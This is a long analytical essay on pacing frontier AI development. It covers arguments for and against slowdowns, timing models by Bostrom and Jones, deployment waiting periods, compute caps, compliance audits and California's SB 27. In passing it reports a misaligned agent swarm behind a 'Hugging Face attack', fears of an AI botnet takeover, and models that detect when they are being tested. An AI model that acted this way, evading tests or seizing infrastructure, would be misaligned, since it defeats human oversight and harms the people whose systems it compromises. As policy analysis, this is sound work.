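Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes what one company can do alone from what requires an agreement. A company that is ahead can "burn a lead" by spending its lead time on safety, but only until the lead runs out. It can also drop out of the race and keep doing safety research, but the others would keep taking the same risks. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is not very hopeful about regulation within a country, and is less hopeful about agreements between countries.

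### From Grace's essay to the July 2026 letter

Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts, argued that people who worried about AI were too quick to dismiss slowing it as unrealistic. They objected that it would mean coordinating too many people, yet many of them had spent a decade or more on the hugely ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence. Grace had no strong view on whether to slow any particular research, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

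Grace's main evidence was that societies often hold back technologies, even valuable ones. Scientists in most countries barely pursue human cloning, for instance, though their governments never explicitly coordinated to prevent it. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The vaccine example shows how much harm caution can do. Few of the technologies on Grace's list had backing from companies as rich as today's AI developers.

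In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to the text that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the signers also wanted developers to build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be good and its risks manageable. Six months was unlikely to be enough time to gain that confidence.

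The companies did not pause. An opinion piece on ArcaMax argues that the letter was wrong, because AI advanced through several more generations and nothing fundamentally broke. That is a fair criticism of the letter's urgency, but the models that followed GPT-4 were too weak to do irreversible harm, so the fact that they did no such harm is poor evidence about much stronger models.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures.

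Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the open letter by the first evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares probably understate support among researchers, because the staff totals include everyone who lists the company as an employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz thinks so many people signed because the organisers asked only for preparation and did not spell out how bad the danger might be.

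Nate Soares disliked the statement for much the same reason. Its signers wrote that a good outcome from AI "is not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20% and others at more than 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he said, the authorities would close it at once. He also doubted that better security or oversight could restrain an AI that was rapidly improving itself.

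### Amodei's change of mind

In January 2026, Amodei thought slowing AI was essentially impossible because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, contrasts this view with Amodei's essay of 12 September, in which he called for pacing and gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The two reasons strengthen each other, because faster progress is more worrying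 when companies can't rely on how their models behave, and it leaves them less time to learn from the attack.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's. They can then examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, check that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Some banking regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way.
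2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Amodei reported in November that the company had begun working with such evaluators. That step does not by itself slow capabilities research, but a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone can check it.

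Other industry leaders have also raised the possibility of slowing down. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Pachocki's view that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the industry might have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. A country could use a year to repair the software in its hospitals and power stations, for example, even if alignment research made no progress.

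The least supported part of Amodei's argument is his claim that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He explains why today's models are worth studying but does not estimate how much of the problem researchers could solve in that time. His critics disagree with him mainly about how much the extra time would help.

### The case for stopping

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, the group would let development resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing to China. It aims to prevent anyone from building existentially dangerous AI until researchers are highly confident that they know how to make it safe.

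The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually. This position fits Soares's worry that alignment may need decades of work that must be done in sequence.

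*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, but revised this to 85 after reading the November essay. Häggström thinks the driver should stop in either case. Slowing down would still make the car safer if the driver could see far enough ahead to brake. Amodei expects evaluators and tests to give that much warning, but Häggström does not.

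Häggström also thinks Anthropic should stop even if its rivals do not, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Amodei replies that a pause is infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

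### The case against slowing

Opponents of a slowdown argue that many people would die during a delay that made AI little safer. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a forum post, supports faster development for the sake of people alive today, who would gain better medicine and more wealth. Its author would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At the current rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, the number is closer to 620 million. The conclusion still holds, because cutting the risk to eight billion people by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation.

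The author also doubts that delay would lower the risk much. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and the author expects AI to become safer in the same way. As a reader replied, this is an odd reason to speed AI up, since people find it harder to adapt when a technology changes very quickly. The author also argues that the good behaviour of current models gives no sign of deception, but the Hugging Face attack has weakened that argument.

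Some economists make a broader argument for speed. As Bostrom summarises it, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could increase the danger in the short run but improve the chance of long-run survival by shortening this period. Getting rich sooner reduces the time spent exposed to a continuing danger, such as nuclear war, but does not help if AI destroys humanity along the way.

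### What another year is worth

Supporters and opponents can both treat the decision as a trade-off. Another year of delay is worth it if

r × L > B + D,

where r is the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, L is what people would lose in that catastrophe, B is the benefit they forgo by waiting, and D is the expected loss from other dangers that powerful AI would have removed.

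In this illustration, the death rate and the level of other extinction risks come from Carlsmith, and the remaining numbers are invented. Suppose a year's delay lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by half a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, the delay prevents an expected 40 million deaths. Suppose also that powerful AI would eventually prevent almost all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, and would remove a 0.1% annual chance of extinction from other causes, which amounts to eight million expected deaths a year. The delay would then lead to about 68 million expected deaths, more than the 40 million it prevents.

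Now suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Raising the chance of survival by half a percentage point then saves about five billion lives in expectation, while the other dangers take about one billion, so the delay is clearly worth it.

| Whose lives count | Expected lives saved by a year's delay | Expected lives lost | Smallest cut in AI risk that justifies the year |
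|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive today | 40 million | 68 million | 0.85 percentage points |
| Those people and 1 trillion future people | 5.04 billion | 1.07 billion | 0.11 percentage points |

The answer therefore depends on whether future generations count. But however many future people are counted, a year's delay must reduce AI risk by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, because other dangers threaten their lives too. In the forum post's example, a ten-year delay reduces AI risk by one percentage point. Other dangers would add about one point of risk over that decade, so the delay would gain nothing even for future people.

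People who ignore future generations can also favour delay. If powerful AI would eventually prevent only a third of deaths, a year's delay loses 28 million lives and saves 40 million. The size of r matters even more. Amodei puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 25%. If all of that were extinction risk, and two more years of research reduced it only to 20%, each year would remove 2.5 percentage points, well above both thresholds. Carlsmith thinks a reduction of between 0.1 and 1 point a year is quite easy to achieve for at least some years, though perhaps not for decades.

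The forum post gives two reasons for leaving future people out. The first is that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over such long periods. That is true of most policies, but extinction's effect on the number of humans is permanent. The second is that an AI that wiped out humanity might build a flourishing civilisation of its own, in which case the loss would be the eight billion people alive at the time. This argument depends on whether such a civilisation would be worth having, which nobody can settle now.

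Whoever makes the decision may also weigh the risk differently from the public. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. For example, an older executive who hopes AGI will cure ageing has a personal reason to deploy it sooner.

### Bostrom's timing model

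Bostrom's paper works out the case for people alive today in detail. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 with it if their death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching now increases their expected lifespan if the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies

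(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would raise life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit falls to 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching, while a delay would keep the option open. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall as safety research advances and asks how long people should wait. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

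| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting pays in this model as long as the risk p falls each year by more than

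m₀(1 − p) − m₁,

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after it. People who die while waiting lose a long future only if the launch would have succeeded, which is why the formula multiplies m₀ by 1 − p. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1 in 1,400, or about 0.07%. With an initial risk of 20%, a year of waiting costs about 1.9 points. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the first year gains about 2 points, so only a short wait is worthwhile.

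The short delays depend heavily on the assumed 2.5% annual death rate. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it is more than three times the actual rate of about 0.75%, which is low because most people alive today are not yet old. At 0.75%, the best delay in the same example is about 11 years instead of eight months. The best delay would really be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. So even on Bostrom's own terms, a moderately high risk and moderate safety progress can justify waiting most of a decade.

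A later version of the model allows the rate of safety progress to change. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system ready to become superintelligent, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. In many cases, the best plan in the model is to reach that point quickly and then pause for several months or a few years before full deployment. This resembles Alexander's advice to save any lead until the last moment, and both plans depend on developers recognising that moment and being able to stop. A pause before deployment would also come too late if a system could do irreversible harm while still inside the company that built it.

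The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait than those who are young and healthy. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. A badly designed one could replace real safety work with paperwork, push research into military programmes or become a permanent ban. Carlsmith shares some of these worries, especially that enforcing a worldwide slowdown would concentrate power.

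Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's claims are narrower. The paper leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and Bostrom writes in the comments that he would not argue that its point of view is the correct one. A reply in the same discussion defends studying that point of view anyway, because voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. The paper may therefore be more useful for predicting what governments will want than for deciding what they should do.

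### Wealth against survival

Many of the promised benefits of AI are economic, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied how much danger they would justify. In his 2024 model, society chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year. Society should stop once another year of growth would add less to the value of life, in percentage terms, than the extinction risk would take away.

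Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes consumption grow 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, and suppose a year of life is worth 6 + ln c, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. Society should then run the AI for 40 years before stopping. There would be a 33% chance that everyone had died by then, but if people survived, they would be about 55 times as rich. If a year of life is instead worth 7 − 1/c, extra wealth soon stops adding much. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached about 4%.

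Both formulas value a year of life today at 6, and nobody can say with confidence which better describes the value of wealth. Under the second formula, even infinite wealth would raise that value only to 7, so it could not justify a single gamble with more than a one in seven chance of extinction. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, reports Jones's similar finding that infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction.

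The acceptable risk is higher if AI also lengthens lives. If AI brought infinite wealth and doubled people's lifespans, the second formula would justify a risk of up to 57%, because a life would be worth 14 units for every 6 today. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates. The economic case for hurrying therefore depends more on medical progress than on growth, and on whether that progress requires the most dangerous kind of AI. If safer, specialised systems could provide much of it, people would lose far less by delaying superintelligence.

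### Using the time

In Bostrom's model, if safety research makes no progress, the best choice is to launch immediately, or never to launch if the risk is extreme. A pause that stopped safety research along with capabilities research would do little good. Carlsmith therefore thinks a slowdown should mainly allow alignment research on real systems, including research done by AI.

Slowing capabilities research while safety research continues is difficult, because the same experiments can advance both. Some pessimists would instead stop both and use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could return to alignment later. This would take decades, and Carlsmith doubts that governments could maintain a ban that long despite changes of leadership and secret research.

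Carlsmith prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability to one long pause followed by a renewed race. Regulators would have to decide what evidence allows a company to proceed, who judges it and which harmless uses of AI can continue in the meantime. The standard of evidence should also reflect what another year of waiting would gain. Requiring something like a mathematical proof of safety could keep people exposed to other dangers for decades to remove a small remaining risk from AI.

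Safety tests could make a slowdown much more efficient. In another version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows at first how dangerous a new system is, and researchers test it repeatedly while they make it safer. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. But the tests have to be informative, and today's models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Developing better tests would therefore be a good use of the first months of any slowdown, since without them nobody could tell whether the rest of the time was making AI safer or when it was safe to continue.

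## How much time particular measures would buy

Stopping one activity for six weeks usually delays powerful AI by less than six weeks. A company that postpones a training run can keep improving its methods and start the run with better ones. A company that waits before using a new model in research can still use the previous model, which may be nearly as good.

In an invented example, researchers work 1.7 times as fast with their old model as they would without AI, and twice as fast with the new one. If they wait 60 days before using the new model, they do 85% (1.7/2) of the work they would have done with it in that time, so the wait sets them back nine days.

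### The takeoff model

Most published estimates of these delays come from one simulation of recursive self-improvement, built by the AI Futures Project. In the simulation, computing power grows along a fixed path. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run, a skill the group calls "research taste". Faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster still. Forecasters estimate the delay from a measure by running the simulation with and without it and comparing when AI reaches certain milestones.

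*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two of these. A superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The simulation has predicted recent progress poorly. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. METR's assessment of Anthropic then implied, by the group's calculation, a factor of 1.7. The group could not work out why the simulation was wrong. When the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.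 All the members who made forecasts now expect that milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

Changing one assumption can move the forecast dates by many months. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant that splits research taste into two skills. The first is picking small experiments whose results hold up at a larger scale, which developers can measure and therefore train for. The second is judging whether a better score means a more useful model, which is much harder to measure. TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if AI acquires both skills at the same rate, as the AI Futures Project assumes, and in February 2029 if it acquires the second a sixth as fast as the first. That 20-month difference is more than anyone expects to gain from any of the measures below, so the estimates are more useful for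 comparing measures than for predicting dates.

### Anthropic's training delay

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He announced the staff transfers to safety and security at the same time. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

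Lifland reports that in the simulation the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company delays a single run, once, while the rest of its research continues. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls the resulting stock of unused improvements a "software overhang". Capabilities may jump when the run starts, because it can use all the improvements together. Before then, another company or government could steal them.

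Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long can erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival while hardly changing when somebody builds dangerous AI.

The delay also gives Anthropic's staff six more weeks to secure and align this particular model before they train it, a safety benefit that the two or three days don't measure. In the first section's terms, the delay raises s, the pace of safety research, more than it lowers p, the pace of capabilities research.

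### Waiting before using new models

Amodei also proposed a legally required waiting period before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier.

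Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's simulation to estimate the effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give figures for superintelligence, and Lifland gives figures for the two earlier milestones.

| Length of wait | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
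| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

A wait can delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies again to every new model. Suppose a company always does its research with a model that is w days behind its best one, and that AI raises the speed of research from a to b on the way to some milestone. If the improvements come in many small steps, the milestone arrives later by roughly

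w × ln(b/a) days.

If research becomes ten times as fast, ln(b/a) is 2.3, so a 14-day wait gains about 32 days and a 60-day wait gains about 138, close to what Gould and Bostock found. If research becomes three times as fast, a 60-day wait gains about 66 days. A waiting period therefore gains the most time when AI speeds up research the most, which is also when people have the least time to react.

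Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of Claude came between the start of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability, six waits would provide a total of 84 days, and only if all capabilities work stopped during each wait.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he asked for in September. They estimate that each day of waiting gains 2.6 days in a 14-day wait and 2.1 days in a 60-day wait. At the lower rate, gaining a full year would take a wait of about 174 days, and probably more, because the gain per day seems to fall as the wait gets longer. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested about nine months.

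Lifland's figures for the 60-to-90-day wait also rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make many improvements without waiting if each was too small to count. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements would eventually add up to enough to trigger a new one. It would also let training continue during the wait. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and unused research would pile up.

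Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Outsiders would then find faults that a company's own testers had missed, and the public would know how capable the companies' internal models were. But releasing a model also gives criminals access to it. Anthropic has paused new releases while it improves its protection against misuse, and under Patel's rule a company in that position could not start the 90 days. That would slow the company further, but could also push it to release a model too early.

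### Limiting computing power

A government could limit the computing power used for capabilities research, instead of restricting which models a company uses. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the rapid progress that follows once AI can improve itself) by a year.

In one illustration, a company now uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for customers and 4% for other research. After a reallocation somewhat milder than the 15% cap, capabilities research would get 19%, customers 51% and other research 11%. The company could earn money from the reassigned chips, so the cap would cost less than shutting them down.

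A simple formula shows why the effect could be so large. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Ryan Greenblatt's in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 15% and its labour stays the same, software progress falls to (15/64)^0.45, or 52%, of its former pace. Work that would have taken a year then takes about 23 months. The slowdown could be greater, because the cut also covers the computing power that runs AI research agents, so the company would lose labour too.

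A cap set at a fixed percentage of a company's computing power allows more computing as the company buys more chips. If its computing power grows by 180% a year, the rate in ronbodkin's variant, 15% of the total will equal 64% of today's total after about 17 months. Research would still be slower than without the cap, but regulators who wanted to hold it to a particular pace would have to keep lowering the percentage. Lifland and colleagues recommended in August that governments measure capabilities directly and adjust the limits to match.

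Tadepalli also disputes METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. A company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy them more computing power, and once this extra computing power is included, AI's own share would fall below half. If this is right, restricting computing power would be more effective, and restricting the use of new models less effective, than METR's figures imply.

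A compute cap slows research at once, while a deployment lag matters most after AI has taken over much of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as equal to or slightly better than lags, and would ideally combine them.

The benefit also depends on where the computing power goes. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take computing power for safety research from either its customers or its capabilities research. Powerful AI arrives later only if the company takes it from capabilities research. But in the model, taking it all from customers, mostly early on, still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by less than one additional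 percentage point.

In Gan's model, extra safety research prevents catastrophes even though capabilities arrive on the same dates. This is a serious challenge to judging measures by the days they gain. But this finding depends on how well computing power can replace time. Computing power helps much less if the missing safety work is a chain of conceptual steps, as Soares believes, or if people cannot check the results quickly enough.

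### Checking compliance

A company could evade any of these rules by doing forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland therefore argues that nearly every form of pacing needs regular, externally audited reports on how a company uses its computing power. The AI Futures Project calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures.

The company would record every job on its chips, including who started it, which model and data it used and how many chip-hours it took. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI and people would sort the jobs into categories such as capabilities research, other research and serving customers. The company would publish the totals in a report, perhaps every two weeks. The report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not counted as capabilities research, so that outsiders could judge whether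 it had classified them honestly. A project's chance of being chosen would be proportional to the computing power it used.

In the full version of the proposal, which has the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that this basic method would fail if a company were determined to cheat. The company could rent chips elsewhere or label capabilities research as safety research. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might actually be using 21%. By Greenblatt's formula, its research would then be about 16% faster than the rule was meant to allow.

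Sorting the jobs brings back the problem of separating safety from capabilities research. Dean and Larsen count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. That closes a loophole, but it would have put RLHF and some interpretability research under the cap. The group's August proposal avoided the problem by requiring companies to spend a minimum share, such as 25%, on research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company has little reason to hide capabilities research in this category, because its rivals can read what it publishes.

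Checking a waiting period takes different evidence. Under annawang's proposal, the wait starts when a company sends an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from a model's exact weights. The auditor can later tell whether a model in use is one the company registered long enough ago, without holding the weights. But a hash can't reveal a model the company never registers, so the auditor also needs to know what is running on all the company's chips. Lifland adds that the company could use a rival's public model for the research, or get a customer to do it.

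Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, could catch some of what the records miss. They can ask researchers what a project is for and check that safeguards work as the company describes. Anthropic has begun working with them, and Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps. While the arrangement is voluntary, the evaluators' access depends on the company. Anthropic dropped the part of METR's assessment that would have examined how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. An auditor would need that figure to enforce a cap.

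### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, known as SB 27. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two pacing mechanisms, both due to start on 1 April 2027:

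- **A cap on computing power.** The largest developers could use no more than a set percentage of their computing power for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents.
- **A waiting period.** For a set time after the last change to a frontier model's weights, these developers could train it further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research.

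The bill would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations. From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing power for safety.

The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait, so nobody can calculate how much time it would gain. Lifland and colleagues think it could gain a year or so, "quite optimistically". They advised the Secure AI Project on the bill, so they are not neutral, but they also list serious weaknesses.

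Most importantly, both mechanisms exempt models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model below this limit can probably outperform the older, larger models that a company could use after waiting several months. The company could therefore do its research with small new models and lose little. It could also leave some research to start-ups, which the rules do not cover, and then obtain the results.

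Enforcement would also come late. Independent checks of the companies' reports on computing power would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts. The authors' median dates for a superhuman AI researcher are all in 2027. The earliest is Daniel Kokotajlo's, in May, a month after the cap would start.

In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill. He would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, because he would have worried too much that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He also supports AB 1, a companion bill that would require embedded evaluators. Congress could still block parts of both bills. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft federal law that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

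### The chance of gaining a year

Estimates of how much time a measure would buy assume that somebody adopts it. Oscar's post *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reports the forecasts of a Swift Centre panel commissioned by the funder Macroscopic Ventures. The panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or compulsory, will delay TED-AI by a year or more.

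The forecasters thought shorter delays were much more likely. Some thought companies' existing safety measures might already have added up to a month of delay. The panel split over whether government rules alone would cause a month's delay, with four members putting the chance at 25–30% and four at 55–70%. The lower group tended to expect powerful AI sooner, which would leave governments less time to act. The forecasters thought states were more likely than the federal government to try pacing but less able to cause a long delay. They also thought an AI-caused catastrophe would make federal action more likely.

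Oscar combined the panel's forecasts with the AI Futures Project's dates and found that pacing delays the median date for TED-AI by seven to nine months. The average delay in the panel's forecast is about eight months, but the median is only about four, because a small chance of a very long delay raises the average. The calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely however soon powerful AI arrives. If governments need years to act, pacing is least likely when powerful AI arrives soon, which is when people most need it.

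### The years that alignment may need

Amodei wants an extra year or two. A 60-day wait would provide about four months of that, and a 15% cap might provide a year. If he is right about how much time is needed, a strict cap combined with a wait could gain roughly enough, but Anthropic's current voluntary steps could not.

The many years of slowdown that Lifland wants would probably require an international agreement. In the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, ten times the gain from the cap. If alignment requires decades of serial research, as Soares fears, no domestic measure with a published estimate would buy nearly enough time. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment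 and security are in a much better place.

For people who think alignment needs many years, a short delay is useful mainly for arranging a longer one. Larsen and Dean say that the year gained from their cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up a more lasting policy. Oscar suggests that the forecasters may have underrated this possibility. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year one ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up and whether it would agree to slow down too. Multiplying those estimates by the panel's 19% gives a chance of a two-year delay between about 3% and 15%.

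## Whether rivals and later catch-up would cancel a slowdown

How fast rivals catch up matters when a company slows down, as it does for a country. If only careful developers slow down, careless ones take the lead, and the world gets dangerous AI slightly later, from people who take less care over safety. This objection assumes that the rivals are close behind and less careful.

### One company

The first assumption holds for American companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart. The best score on Epoch AI's tests of its own work rose sharply between October and November 2026, so a company that made no progress for even a month could lose first place.

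To put numbers on the second assumption, suppose the leading company would build powerful AI with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a rival three months behind would build it with a 15% chance. If a year of safety research removes 2.5 percentage points of risk, as in an earlier example, three months remove about 0.6. If the leader stops alone, the extra research time lowers the risk by 0.6 points, but letting the rival build the AI instead raises it by five. Stopping becomes the better choice if the two companies' risks differ by less than 0.6 points. People who think no company is anywhere near careful enough, as Häggström and Mowshowitz do, have less reason to care which one leads.

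### The race to the top

Amodei also thinks a careful company can make its rivals more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and other companies copy it once recruits, customers or journalists start to care about it. They can also adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Amodei distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He admits there is a tension, because the leading company has more influence on its rivals' practices but also accelerates the whole field by being ahead.

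The spread of embedded evaluators is a partial test of Amodei's account. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September 2026, and 17 days later the White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry, which fits his account. But prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter rules for weeks, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so Anthropic's example may have made little difference.

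Mowshowitz objects that if a company races to superintelligence in order to lead a "race to the top" on safety, it draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic's "top" is still far too low and a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that a company in second place can still influence others, but says it has less influence. They disagree about how much extra influence first place brings and how much pursuing it speeds up everyone else, and nobody has measured either.

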